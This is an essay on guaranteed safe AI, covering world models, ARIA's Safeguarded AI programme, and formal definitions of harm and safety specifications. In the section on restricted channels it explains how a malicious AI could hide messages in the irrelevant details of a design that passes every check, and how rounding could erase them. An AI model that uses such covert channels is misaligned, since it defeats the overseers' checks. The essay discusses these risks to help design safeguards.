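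*noDice* (2026) warns that a programming language that naively combines chance and unknown choices can give different answers depending on how the steps of a program are grouped. In the language that Liell-Cock and Staton designed, every unknown has a name. A modeller who gives the lock one name gets the answer one half, which suits a lock that jams by accident. Using a separate name for each result of the coin gives the full range, which suits an intelligent opponent. A world model for AI will often need separate names, which lead to much wider sets.

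### Joining models together

A model of a power station or a hospital would have to be built from models of its parts. Lynch (2023), in *Relational Composition of Physical Systems*, follows the engineer Jan Willems in treating a model as a rule that allows some behaviours and excludes the rest. When two systems are connected, the combined system can behave only in ways that both models and the connection allow.

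With John Baez and Joe Moeller, Lynch had already worked this out for thermodynamic equilibrium. Baez, Lynch and Moeller (2021), in *Compositional Thermostatics*, define a thermostatic system as a set of states that one can mix in any proportion, together with a function S that gives each state an entropy. The entropy of a mixture must be at least the weighted average of the entropies of its ingredients. To join systems, one writes down which combined states x are compatible with a description y of the whole, and gives y the highest entropy among them:

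S(y) = sup { S(x) : x is compatible with y }

Take two water tanks with heat capacities C₁ and C₂ and energies U₁ and U₂, which can exchange heat but have a fixed total energy U. Their joint entropy is

C₁ log U₁ + C₂ log U₂, with U₁ + U₂ = U

The total entropy is highest when U₁/C₁ equals U₂/C₂. In this idealized model, energy divided by heat capacity is the absolute temperature, so the two tanks reach the same temperature. For example, 100 litres at 80 °C and 50 litres at 20 °C settle at 60 °C. Apart from a constant, the resulting entropy is that of a single tank with heat capacity C₁ + C₂, so an engineer can treat the two tanks as one when attaching a third.

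Baez and colleagues prove that this works in general, and that joining systems in stages gives the same result as joining them all at once. They state the theorem in category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how things combine. In their formalism, if no state satisfies all the constraints, the entropy of the whole system is minus infinity, so a program can detect inconsistent assumptions by checking one value. In the earlier examples, such assumptions could go unnoticed.

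The theorem doesn't supply the heat capacities. It also assumes that the wall between the tanks conducts heat and that no heat escapes to the room. It covers only the final equilibrium, so it can't determine how long the tanks take to reach it. In his thesis, Lynch extends the approach to moving systems by connecting them through the power that flows between them. This power is voltage times current in a wire, force times speed in a rod, and pressure times flow in a pipe, so a motor and a pump can be parts of one model. But the theory covers only reversible processes, which excludes the friction in a real pump.

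Composition also depends on a complete list of the ways parts can affect each other. In the usual model of computer memory, neighbouring rows of cells don't affect each other, but in real memory they can, and Rowhammer attacks exploit this. Correct proofs about joining the parts, based on this model, would not have revealed the interaction.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is spending £59 million to develop these methods. Its Safeguarded AI programme began in mid-2024 under Dalrymple and is due to finish at the end of 2027. The original plan was to build mathematical tools, pay one organisation £18 million to develop AI that could use them, and demonstrate the results in industry. Nine teams began work on applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

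In November 2025, just before applications closed, ARIA dropped the £18 million project and put the money into the tools instead. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that every leading AI model of the past year had been more capable than he expected. He thought general-purpose models would soon acquire many of the necessary skills anyway, and that he would probably have selected none of the applicants.

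Nora Ammann has since taken over as director, with Dalrymple as an adviser. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, Ammann adds a political reason for the change. The programme had hoped to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs against a formal model. International agreement now looks less likely to come in time, so the programme aims to make society more resilient.

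ARIA also cancelled a planned second round of projects on physical systems and made cybersecurity its main application. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes eight new projects that share £22 million, with targets ranging from the containment of AI agents to the code on millions of Android devices. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* advertises a further call that offers £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team.

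So far the results are mostly theory and groundwork. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists more than a dozen theory projects, some already closed, and Staton leads an active one. The most concrete physical application that ARIA highlights is in pharmaceutical supply chains. That team has interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, modeled the industry's processes mathematically and identified promising uses, which it is now working with companies to build and test. The work does not yet provide a guarantee about a supply chain.

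ARIA attributes its turn to software to the speed of AI progress, not to any failure to model physical systems, so the change is weak evidence that such models are impossible. However, the programme will now produce less evidence on the question than originally planned.

### Dickson's argument

Andrew Dickson argued in a 2024 essay that researchers will not obtain strong guarantees about what AI systems do in the physical world. At best, they will get guarantees about rough approximations over short periods. He reasoned that a proof is about symbols, which someone has to connect to the world, and that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. Even with complete rules, a prediction would need detailed measurements of the starting conditions, which nobody can make for the threats that matter most, such as an engineered virus.

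Dickson is right that the models will be rough, but rough models can still support a guarantee. The tank's controller worked with a sensor that could be wrong by 13 °C in either direction. A guarantee fails if the set of possibilities it covers leaves out the truth or is so wide that no useful action is safe for all of them.

The claim about short periods holds for predictions, whose errors usually grow, but not for invariants. The proof about the mass on a spring showed that the mass never goes farther than 0.1 metres, and this bound is as valid after a year as after a second. In practice, the proof's assumptions stop being true as springs crack and sensors collect limescale, so a guarantee for a real machine lasts only as long as someone maintains and inspects the machine.

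Omohundro agreed with most of Dickson's specific points but drew a different conclusion. He replied that his answer to the halting problem also applies to physical systems, because engineers can design new ones whose safety is easy to prove. He expects AI to make this cheap, although he concedes that older systems will stay vulnerable during a difficult transition. Even an untrusted AI system could propose such designs, as long as it also supplied the proofs.

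The tank shows what such a design might look like. Suppose it holds 100 litres, loses at least 2 watts for every degree it is above room temperature, and stands in a room that never gets above 25 °C. With a heater of only 120 watts, the water cannot get hotter than 25 + 120/2 = 85 °C, even if the sensor fails, the relay welds shut or an AI controller outputs the wrong commands. However, heating the water from 10 to 60 °C takes about three days. The proof also depends on a new measurement, the heat loss. If someone wraps the tank in a jacket that halves the heat loss, the water can boil.

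Software has the best examples of design for verification. The seL4 kernel, the core of an operating system, is small because its designers meant to verify it. In August 2026, the company Proofcraft completed a proof that, on one widely used family of processors, seL4 prevents a program from learning information without authorisation (Proofcraft, 2026). Proofcraft had proved in 2024 that the code works correctly on those processors, and in 2025 that programs cannot tamper with one another's data. Each proof comes with a list of assumptions. According to Ammann, seL4 withstood sustained attacks by testers when it ran on a helicopter with people on board.

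### Machines, organisms and people

Omohundro's reply works best for things that people build. Manufacturers can make thousands of nearly identical parts, test some of them to destruction, and change the design if the model does not fit. Engineers can also keep a machine inside the range where its model holds. They can do none of this with a virus or a stock market.

A programmer in the debate over Dickson's essay showed how quickly the problem grows even within software. It is possible to prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions. It is far harder to prove that the program never sends a harmless-looking series of requests that triggers an unknown bug in a database elsewhere on the internet, because that would require a model of every other system the program might reach.

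Living things are even harder to model, because nobody designed them to a specification. Tegmark and Omohundro want to control DNA synthesizers, and a verifier could prove that such a machine refuses every order that matches a list of known pathogens. But a strand of 200 letters has about 10¹²⁰ possible sequences, and no law of biology determines which of them would be dangerous in a human body. Conservation of energy and the second law of thermodynamics can't be used to identify the dangerous ones, because both laws permit every sequence.

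The evidence available for organisms is statistical. Engineers can prove that a pump feeding a drug into a patient's vein never delivers more than 5 milligrams an hour, given some measurements of its motor and valves, but whether that dose is safe has to be tested in a clinical trial. If none of 3,000 patients has a serious reaction, the true rate of such reactions is below about one in a thousand with 95% confidence. A world model can include that figure, but the figure applies only to patients like those in the trial, and further analysis of the pump will not improve it.

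Dalrymple and colleagues propose modelling people's behaviour as a set of possible actions. This worked for ACAS X because the model let the pilot do anything during the delay but limited the aircraft's vertical acceleration to half of g, which kept the set small. There is no such limit on what people might do after reading a message from an AI system. They might ignore it, sell their shares or attack a neighbour. If the model allows all of these, the verifier can approve only a system that sends no messages. If the model leaves some out, the guarantee depends on a theory of human behaviour that nobody has tested well enough.

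Ammann's plan makes a similar distinction, suggesting that for models of epidemics, ecosystems and the economy, the aim may have to shift "from correctness to consistency". A verifier would then check that the parts of a model are consistent with one another and with the available evidence. This could catch many mistakes in a model that ministers use to plan for an epidemic. But several consistent models can fit the same evidence and make different predictions, so a proof based on any one of them would not show that a policy is safe.

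## Stating what counts as safe

Even a perfect model of a power station or a patient would not determine which outcomes are acceptable. Someone has to define those separately, and some definitions are much easier to write than others. Engineers know exactly what it means to guarantee that an electricity grid's "frequency stays within 1% of 50 Hz", but a guarantee that "nobody is harmed by an outage" is harder to define.

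The large generators on a grid turn in step, and their speed sets the frequency f. If demand exceeds supply by a power P, the shortfall comes out of the generators' energy of rotation E, and the frequency falls at the rate

Pf/(2E)

When E is 200 gigajoules, the loss of a 1-gigawatt power station lowers the frequency by an eighth of a hertz each second, so the frequency leaves the permitted range after about four seconds unless reserves take over. A verifier can therefore calculate how fast the reserves must respond and use a cheap meter to check whether they did.

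No instrument measures harm. On 9 August 2019, two power stations in Great Britain failed almost together and the grid frequency fell to 48.8 Hz. Automatic relays then cut off about a million customers to stop it falling further, as engineers had intended. Some train passengers were stuck for hours. One could say that the relays harmed these passengers, or that they protected everyone from a much larger blackout.

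The frequency is a useful proxy for harm as long as grid operators also care about their customers. A program that only had to meet the frequency limit at the lowest cost might stop paying for reserves and disconnect a town whenever supply ran short. Dalrymple and colleagues warn of this effect, known as Goodhart's law, in which a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

### Levels of specification

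Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked. The grid examples below are not theirs.

| Level | Specification | For a grid controller |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | It minimizes cost |
| 1 | Human judges evaluate the system | Engineers review its decisions |
| 2 | A rule in ordinary language, which an opaque AI system interprets | "Do not endanger customers" |
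| 3 | Hand-written formal rules for limited properties | Frequency stays between 49.5 and 50.5 Hz |
| 4 | Formal logic that uses neural networks to recognize some human concepts | No outage at any address that a network classes as medically vulnerable |
| 5 | Formal rules built from parts that AI writes and people audit | Thousands of rules about hospitals, lifts and traffic lights |
| 6 | Hand-written formal rules for safety as a whole | A complete definition of harm from an outage |
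| 7 | Everything people might want, in every context | Nobody has one |

The proofs about near mid-air collisions and the distance between cars are at level 3, as is the rule that a program must not crash. A guarantee that an AI assistant never gives harmful advice would need at least level 4 and a world model that predicts the consequences of each piece of advice. One could instead require that the assistant never give advice it *believes* to be harmful, but then the verifier would need a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network.

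Dalrymple and colleagues also require that a system be able to satisfy its specification completely. "At most one blackout in ten years" meets this requirement, but "the fewer blackouts, the better" does not, because a system could always sacrifice something else to make blackouts a little rarer.

### Two definitions of harm

Level 6 requires a definition of harm. Philosophers have tried for decades to provide one, and one of them, Ben Bradley, concluded that harm is a jumbled notion that they should replace with better-behaved ones. Computer scientists have since proposed formal definitions.

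Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, start from the most widely accepted philosophical account, by which an action harms a person if she would have been better off without it. They compare the actual outcome y with the outcomes y* that a chosen default action might have produced. The harm is

h = Σ P(y* | what actually happened) × max(0, U(y*) − U(y))

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes y*, and U measures how good an outcome is for the person. The probabilities come from a causal model of how actions and hidden facts about the person affect the outcome.

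Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, replace the default action with a default level of well-being. In their definition an action harms a person under two conditions:

- She ends up below the default level.
- The action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

Their test for causation lets us hold other facts fixed while changing the action. This matters when a second threat would have caused the same harm. If a man dies of a heart attack a moment before a cannonball would have killed him, he would have died even without the heart attack. But the cannonball did not in fact kill him. If we hold that fact fixed and remove the heart attack, he lives, so the heart attack caused his death and harmed him.

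### One disease and two treatments

Richens and colleagues illustrate their definition with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom die. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. 80% of patients survive under either treatment, but doctors prefer treatment 1.

To calculate the harm, Richens and colleagues assume that patients differ in three independent traits. Half of the patients would recover on their own, 40% are resistant to treatment 1, and 20% are allergic to treatment 2. These traits divide every 100 patients into six groups.

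| Patients | Untreated | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | live | live | live |
| 24 | die | live | live |
| 16 | die | die | live |
| 10 | live | live | die |
| 6 | die | live | die |
| 4 | die | die | die |

If the default action is no treatment, treatment 2 harms the ten patients who would have recovered on their own. Treatment 1 harms nobody, because everyone who dies after it would have died without treatment.

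*Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) analyses the same example, using a cured patient as the default level. It finds that treatment 1 harms 16 patients, the ones treatment 2 would have saved, and that treatment 2 harms all 20 patients it kills. Four of those 20 would have died whatever the doctor did, but they count as harmed because the drug killed them before the disease could.

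Both definitions explain why doctors prefer treatment 1. But neither can be applied to clinical trial results alone, since each patient receives only one treatment. A trial gives only the totals, here 50 deaths in 100 without treatment and 20 with either drug. Either drug could have harmed none of those 20, if they would all have died anyway, or all of them, if they would all have survived untreated. Only assumptions about how the drugs work narrow this to ten people harmed by treatment 2 and none by treatment 1.

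Richens and colleagues prove that the causal model is needed to avoid needlessly harmful actions, meaning those for which another action would do at least as well for the person with less harm. If a designer scores an AI system only on its actions and their outcomes, without a causal model, then under mild conditions some change in circumstances would make the best-scoring action needlessly harmful.

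### The choice of baseline

The patient table also shows how much the figures depend on the default. The last row uses Beckers and colleagues' definition, and its figure for untreated patients follows from their reasoning about the two drugs.

| Baseline | Harmed if untreated | Harmed by treatment 1 | Harmed by treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Treatment 1 | 30 | 0 | 16 |
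| Treatment 2 | 40 | 16 | 0 |
| The well-being of a cured patient | 46 | 16 | 20 |

Lieb and Yngvason also had to choose reference states to define entropy, but a different choice changes only the unit and the zero point, not which of two states has more entropy. A different baseline for harm, however, can reverse the order of the two treatments. Someone therefore has to make a substantive judgement about which baseline to use, and they can't check that judgement with a proof.

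Beckers and colleagues object that measuring harm against a default action can hide real harm. Suppose a doctor follows the guidelines in prescribing a drug, and her patient dies of a rare allergic reaction to it. She has plainly harmed him, but if following the guidelines is the default, the calculated harm is zero. Richens and colleagues reply that the default is only a point of comparison and need not be what the doctor ought to do. To find out whether the drug itself is harmful, one compares it with no treatment.

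They also give counterexamples to the rival definition. In one, a soldier is drowning and his officer does not swim out to him. One sniper would shoot the soldier if the officer tried, and another shoots him because the officer does not. The soldier dies either way. But if we keep fixed the fact that the first sniper did not fire, a rescue would have succeeded, so the definition implies that the officer harmed the soldier. I think most people would disagree. The definition gives the wrong answer here because it lets us keep facts fixed, which is also why it gives the right answer for the heart attack.

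Both groups defend the flexibility of their definitions. Beckers and colleagues point out that reasonable people disagree about defaults, and that a formal definition at least shows where they disagree. In their main example, a driverless car will hit a stationary vehicle in 8 seconds, and its driver, Bob, is allowed 10 seconds to take over. The car steers into a fence and injures him slightly. The manufacturer's model contains two options, the fence or the much worse collision. Bob's model adds a third, in which the car alerts him and he swerves to safety. The car therefore took the least harmful option under the manufacturer's model but not under Bob's.

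This is useful in a courtroom, where people argue about a single event afterwards, but a verifier needs the default and the list of options in advance, for every situation the system might meet. Suppose a woman's home ventilator stops when relays disconnect her district, seconds before the whole grid would have collapsed. If the default is to leave her district connected, the relays did not harm her, because she would have lost power anyway. If the default is the well-being of someone with an uninterrupted supply, the relays did harm her. Richens and colleagues can reproduce the second answer by following only some of the causal paths. The guarantee "Nobody is harmed by an outage" can therefore be true or false of the same event, depending on settings that few of its readers would think to check.

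Another setting is how strongly to avoid harm. Richens and colleagues subtract λ times the expected harm from the expected benefit to the patient. For the drug aripiprazole, setting λ to 100 lowers the best dose from 19.3 to 17.3 milligrams a day and reduces its effectiveness only slightly. But if treatment 2 were the only drug available for the disease above, it would score 80 − 10λ per hundred patients, counting each survivor as 1, while no treatment would score 50. With any λ above 3, an AI doctor would leave everyone untreated, and 30 more patients in every hundred would die.

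### Utility and entropy

Both definitions of harm rely on a utility function U, which economists construct much as Lieb and Yngvason construct entropy. Candeal and colleagues noted this parallel in 2001. In each case, one starts with an order and looks for numbers that represent it. The order is based on whether one state can turn into another in thermodynamics, and on whether a person considers one outcome at least as good as another in economics.

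John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s how to get the number. Let X₀ be a very bad outcome, such as death, and X₁ a very good one, such as full health. The utility of an outcome X in between is

U(X) = sup { λ : X is at least as good as a chance λ of X₁ and 1 − λ of X₀ }

Suppose a blind woman would accept an operation that either restores her sight or kills her, but only if the chance of success is above 95%. On a scale where death is 0 and sight is 1, blindness then has a utility of 0.95 for her. The definition of entropy has the same form, with a fraction λ of the material in place of a chance λ. Like entropy, utility is unique except for its unit and zero point.

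A single scale also requires the same assumption, that any two outcomes can be compared. The economist Robert Aumann called this perhaps the most questionable assumption of utility theory. Someone who has to choose between losing her sight and losing her hearing may be unable to rank them. If she considered them equally bad, £100 in compensation for one of them would decide the matter, but it probably would not. Defenders of comparability answer that she is merely unsure of her own preference, and that she would choose if a surgeon could save only one. But a forced choice would not show that she had a stable ranking, because she might choose differently the next day.

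### Harms to different people

A safety specification for a grid has to rank harms to millions of people, and a separate utility scale for each person does not help much. If we multiply all of one person's utilities by ten, the new scale describes her choices just as well, but she counts ten times as much in any total.

The entropies of different systems have matching units because the systems can exchange heat, for example through a copper thread that brings two bodies to the same temperature. We have no equivalent way to match units of harm between people. Money comes closest, and economists measure harms by what people would pay to avoid them. But a rich man will pay more than a poor one to avoid the same broken leg, so the rich man's injury counts as the greater harm on this scale.

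The best argument for ranking harms across people anyway is that governments cannot avoid such choices, and inconsistent choices lead to avoidable deaths. If a health service spends £2 million to prevent one death in one programme and £200,000 in another, it could move £2 million from the first to the second and save ten people for every one it loses. This argument is convincing for deaths, which most people are willing to count equally, but it does not establish how to weigh a death against a headache.

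The philosopher Alastair Norcross described a case in which people's rankings run in a circle, as Beckers and colleagues recount:

- One premature death seems worse than five million moderate headaches.
- Five million headaches seem worse than five million people each taking a one-in-a-million risk of death, since people with headaches drive to the pharmacy.
- Five million such risks seem worse than one death, if the risk comes from a poisonous gas.

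No scale can represent a circular ranking, just as no entropy function could increase at every step of a process that returns to its starting state. Beckers and colleagues reply that the circle combines two different risks. They argue that people treat the familiar risk of driving as zero and exaggerate the unfamiliar risk of the gas, and that the contradiction disappears once each risk has its own weight.

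That describes people's reactions well, but it is a poor basis for a specification, because five people can be expected to die in either case. In another example from the same paper, a driverless car has a fatal accident on one trip in a million at the speed limit and on one in two million at 80% of it. If the designer treats such small probabilities as zero, the faster car counts as less harmful because it saves time, even though it kills 500 more people over a billion trips. Beckers and colleagues acknowledge that policy-makers have to decide how far to follow people's reactions.

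Adding up harms also leaves out who bears them. *On Modeling Human Perceptions of Allocation Policies with Uncertain Outcomes* (2021) studies policies that spread the same expected harm differently over a population. A policy that is certain to kill one particular person out of a thousand has the same expected harm as one that exposes all thousand to a one-in-a-thousand risk of death. If people treat that risk as one in a hundred, the second policy feels like ten deaths. But psychologists also find that people are especially troubled by a policy that singles out a victim, which favours the second policy. Beckers and colleagues suggest adding a penalty whenever the average harm to a protected group exceeds the general average by a set amount. Someone must still choose the groups, the amount and the penalty.

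A specification can also do without a complete ranking. For self-driving cars, Dalrymple and colleagues mention a "rulebook", a set of rules in which some take priority over others and some pairs are unranked. For example, not hitting a cyclist would take priority over staying in lane. A verifier can prove that the car never breaks a higher rule to keep a lower one. When two rules are unranked, it can't prove which one the car should break, so the designers have to accept either choice or leave the decision to a person. Leaving rules unranked seems more honest than inventing a rate for trading one against another, but it gives weaker guarantees where people disagree most.

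### Failures in other systems

Harm can also reach people through systems that nobody thought to include. In the debate over Dickson's essay, the programmer who raised the problem of an unknown database bug contrasted it with a similar-sounding but easier task, proving that a program withstands every attack. That proof requires a model of only the program itself, because the attacks are all its possible inputs.

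There is no complete list of the ways a program might damage other systems, and making the specification more general does not help. For any message, a programmer could write a system that crashes when it receives it, so a program that is harmless to every *conceivable* system must send no messages. If the specification covers only the systems people have modelled, it omits any system with an unknown bug.

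### Narrow properties

Omohundro's main answer is to prove more modest properties. He would have DNA synthesizers make only sequences that carry a regulator's digital signature, with hardware that erases its keys if anyone tampers with it. Engineers can state this property exactly, and the verifier doesn't have to recognize dangerous DNA. The regulator must judge which sequences are dangerous instead, and may sign a harmful one by mistake. Requiring approval for every new sequence also slows research.

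He would also verify the systems that receive requests. If the database provably handles every possible series of requests, nobody needs to prove that the senders are harmless. This is probably the best reply for software, but engineers can't make a human reader impossible to mislead. Another participant pointed out that a hostile AI could also act outside the protected infrastructure.

A narrow property is sometimes easier to state for a whole machine than for its parts. Nobody can define exactly what it means for a neural network to recognize a pedestrian correctly, but we can state "the car does not hit anyone" without that definition. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend writing specifications for the whole machine where possible.

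### Restricted channels

Another approach is to limit how an AI system can affect the world. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a system that interacts only with a theorem prover and can only add proved statements to a library. Dalrymple has also suggested robots that install solar panels and talk to people only from a fixed script. Because the script is fixed, a verifier can ignore most of what people might do in response.

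The drawback is that such a system cannot give advice, teach or negotiate. Dalrymple accepts that people may have to do without open conversation with the most capable systems until someone solves the harder problem of specifying human values.

A restricted channel can also carry hidden messages. Dalrymple acknowledges that a malicious system might hide them in irrelevant details of an engineering design that passes every check. If each of a design's 1,000 dimensions could take any of ten values without affecting safety, the choice of values could encode about 400 characters of text. He proposes penalizing needless complexity, but a critic replied that a system can also manipulate people by leaving things out, which adds no complexity. A trusted program could at least erase a message hidden in the dimensions by rounding each one to a standard size, though this would reduce performance somewhat.

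### Cautious specifications

A specification can also be stricter than safety requires. For example, it might require that an AI system have no incentive to influence anything outside its task. Or, if nobody knows which of several definitions of harm is right, it might require every action to satisfy all of them. Combining definitions this way can rule out most useful actions, even if each definition permits nearly all of them. If there are 20 definitions and each independently permits 90% of the useful actions, only about 12% of those actions satisfy all 20.

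Critics of guaranteed safe AI worry that such a system would do nothing, or would steer the world onto whatever path scores as least harmful and keep it there. Dalrymple agrees that doing nothing is the most likely failure. He thinks careful definitions can prevent the second, and some valuable tasks, such as installing the solar panels, remain possible.

Strict rules can also conflict. For example, no controller can obey both "never disconnect a customer" and "keep the frequency within 1%" when a large power station fails and the reserves run out. Such a conflict is less dangerous than a contradiction in the world model, which makes every safety claim provable. Conflicting requirements make it impossible to prove any controller safe, so the engineers will at least notice the problem and have to decide which rule to relax.

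### Writing specifications with AI

In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues expected AI systems to help by proposing specifications, criticizing them and finding cases where two candidates differ. Finding these cases may be the most useful, because people often judge a case more easily than a definition. Suppose one draft forbids any outage longer than four hours, and another forbids any outage at a home with medical equipment. An AI system could point out that a 20-minute cut to a ventilator violates only the second, and that a town without heating for six hours in January violates only the first. A reviewer who sees both cases will probably want to combine the rules. If each case eliminates half of the remaining candidates, ten cases are enough to choose among a thousand.

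The 2026 projects still relied on people for the crucial judgements. Anthropic's proofs about software libraries started from programmers' existing tests, and in the Yang–Mills case physicists decided what the theorem should state.

An AI system could also infer a specification from what people do. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that even unlimited data often fits several goals. If a grid operator always reconnects hospitals first, she may be protecting patients or following a list. The records fit both explanations until a new clinic opens that is not on the list. Dalrymple and colleagues also describe an alternative, which treats the AI system and a person as players in a game with a shared score, where only the person knows the scoring rule. The AI system then has a reason to ask questions and accept correction. However, any proof about the game depends on a model of how people's behaviour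 reveals what they want.

If reviewers fully understand a case and still disagree, more cases will not help. Some will say the relays harmed the woman on the ventilator, and others will blame the failed power stations. Dalrymple and colleagues say that society should ideally decide which risks are acceptable through collective deliberation. An AI system can show the participants what each choice would permit, but it cannot measure the right baseline the way an engineer measures the stiffness of steel.
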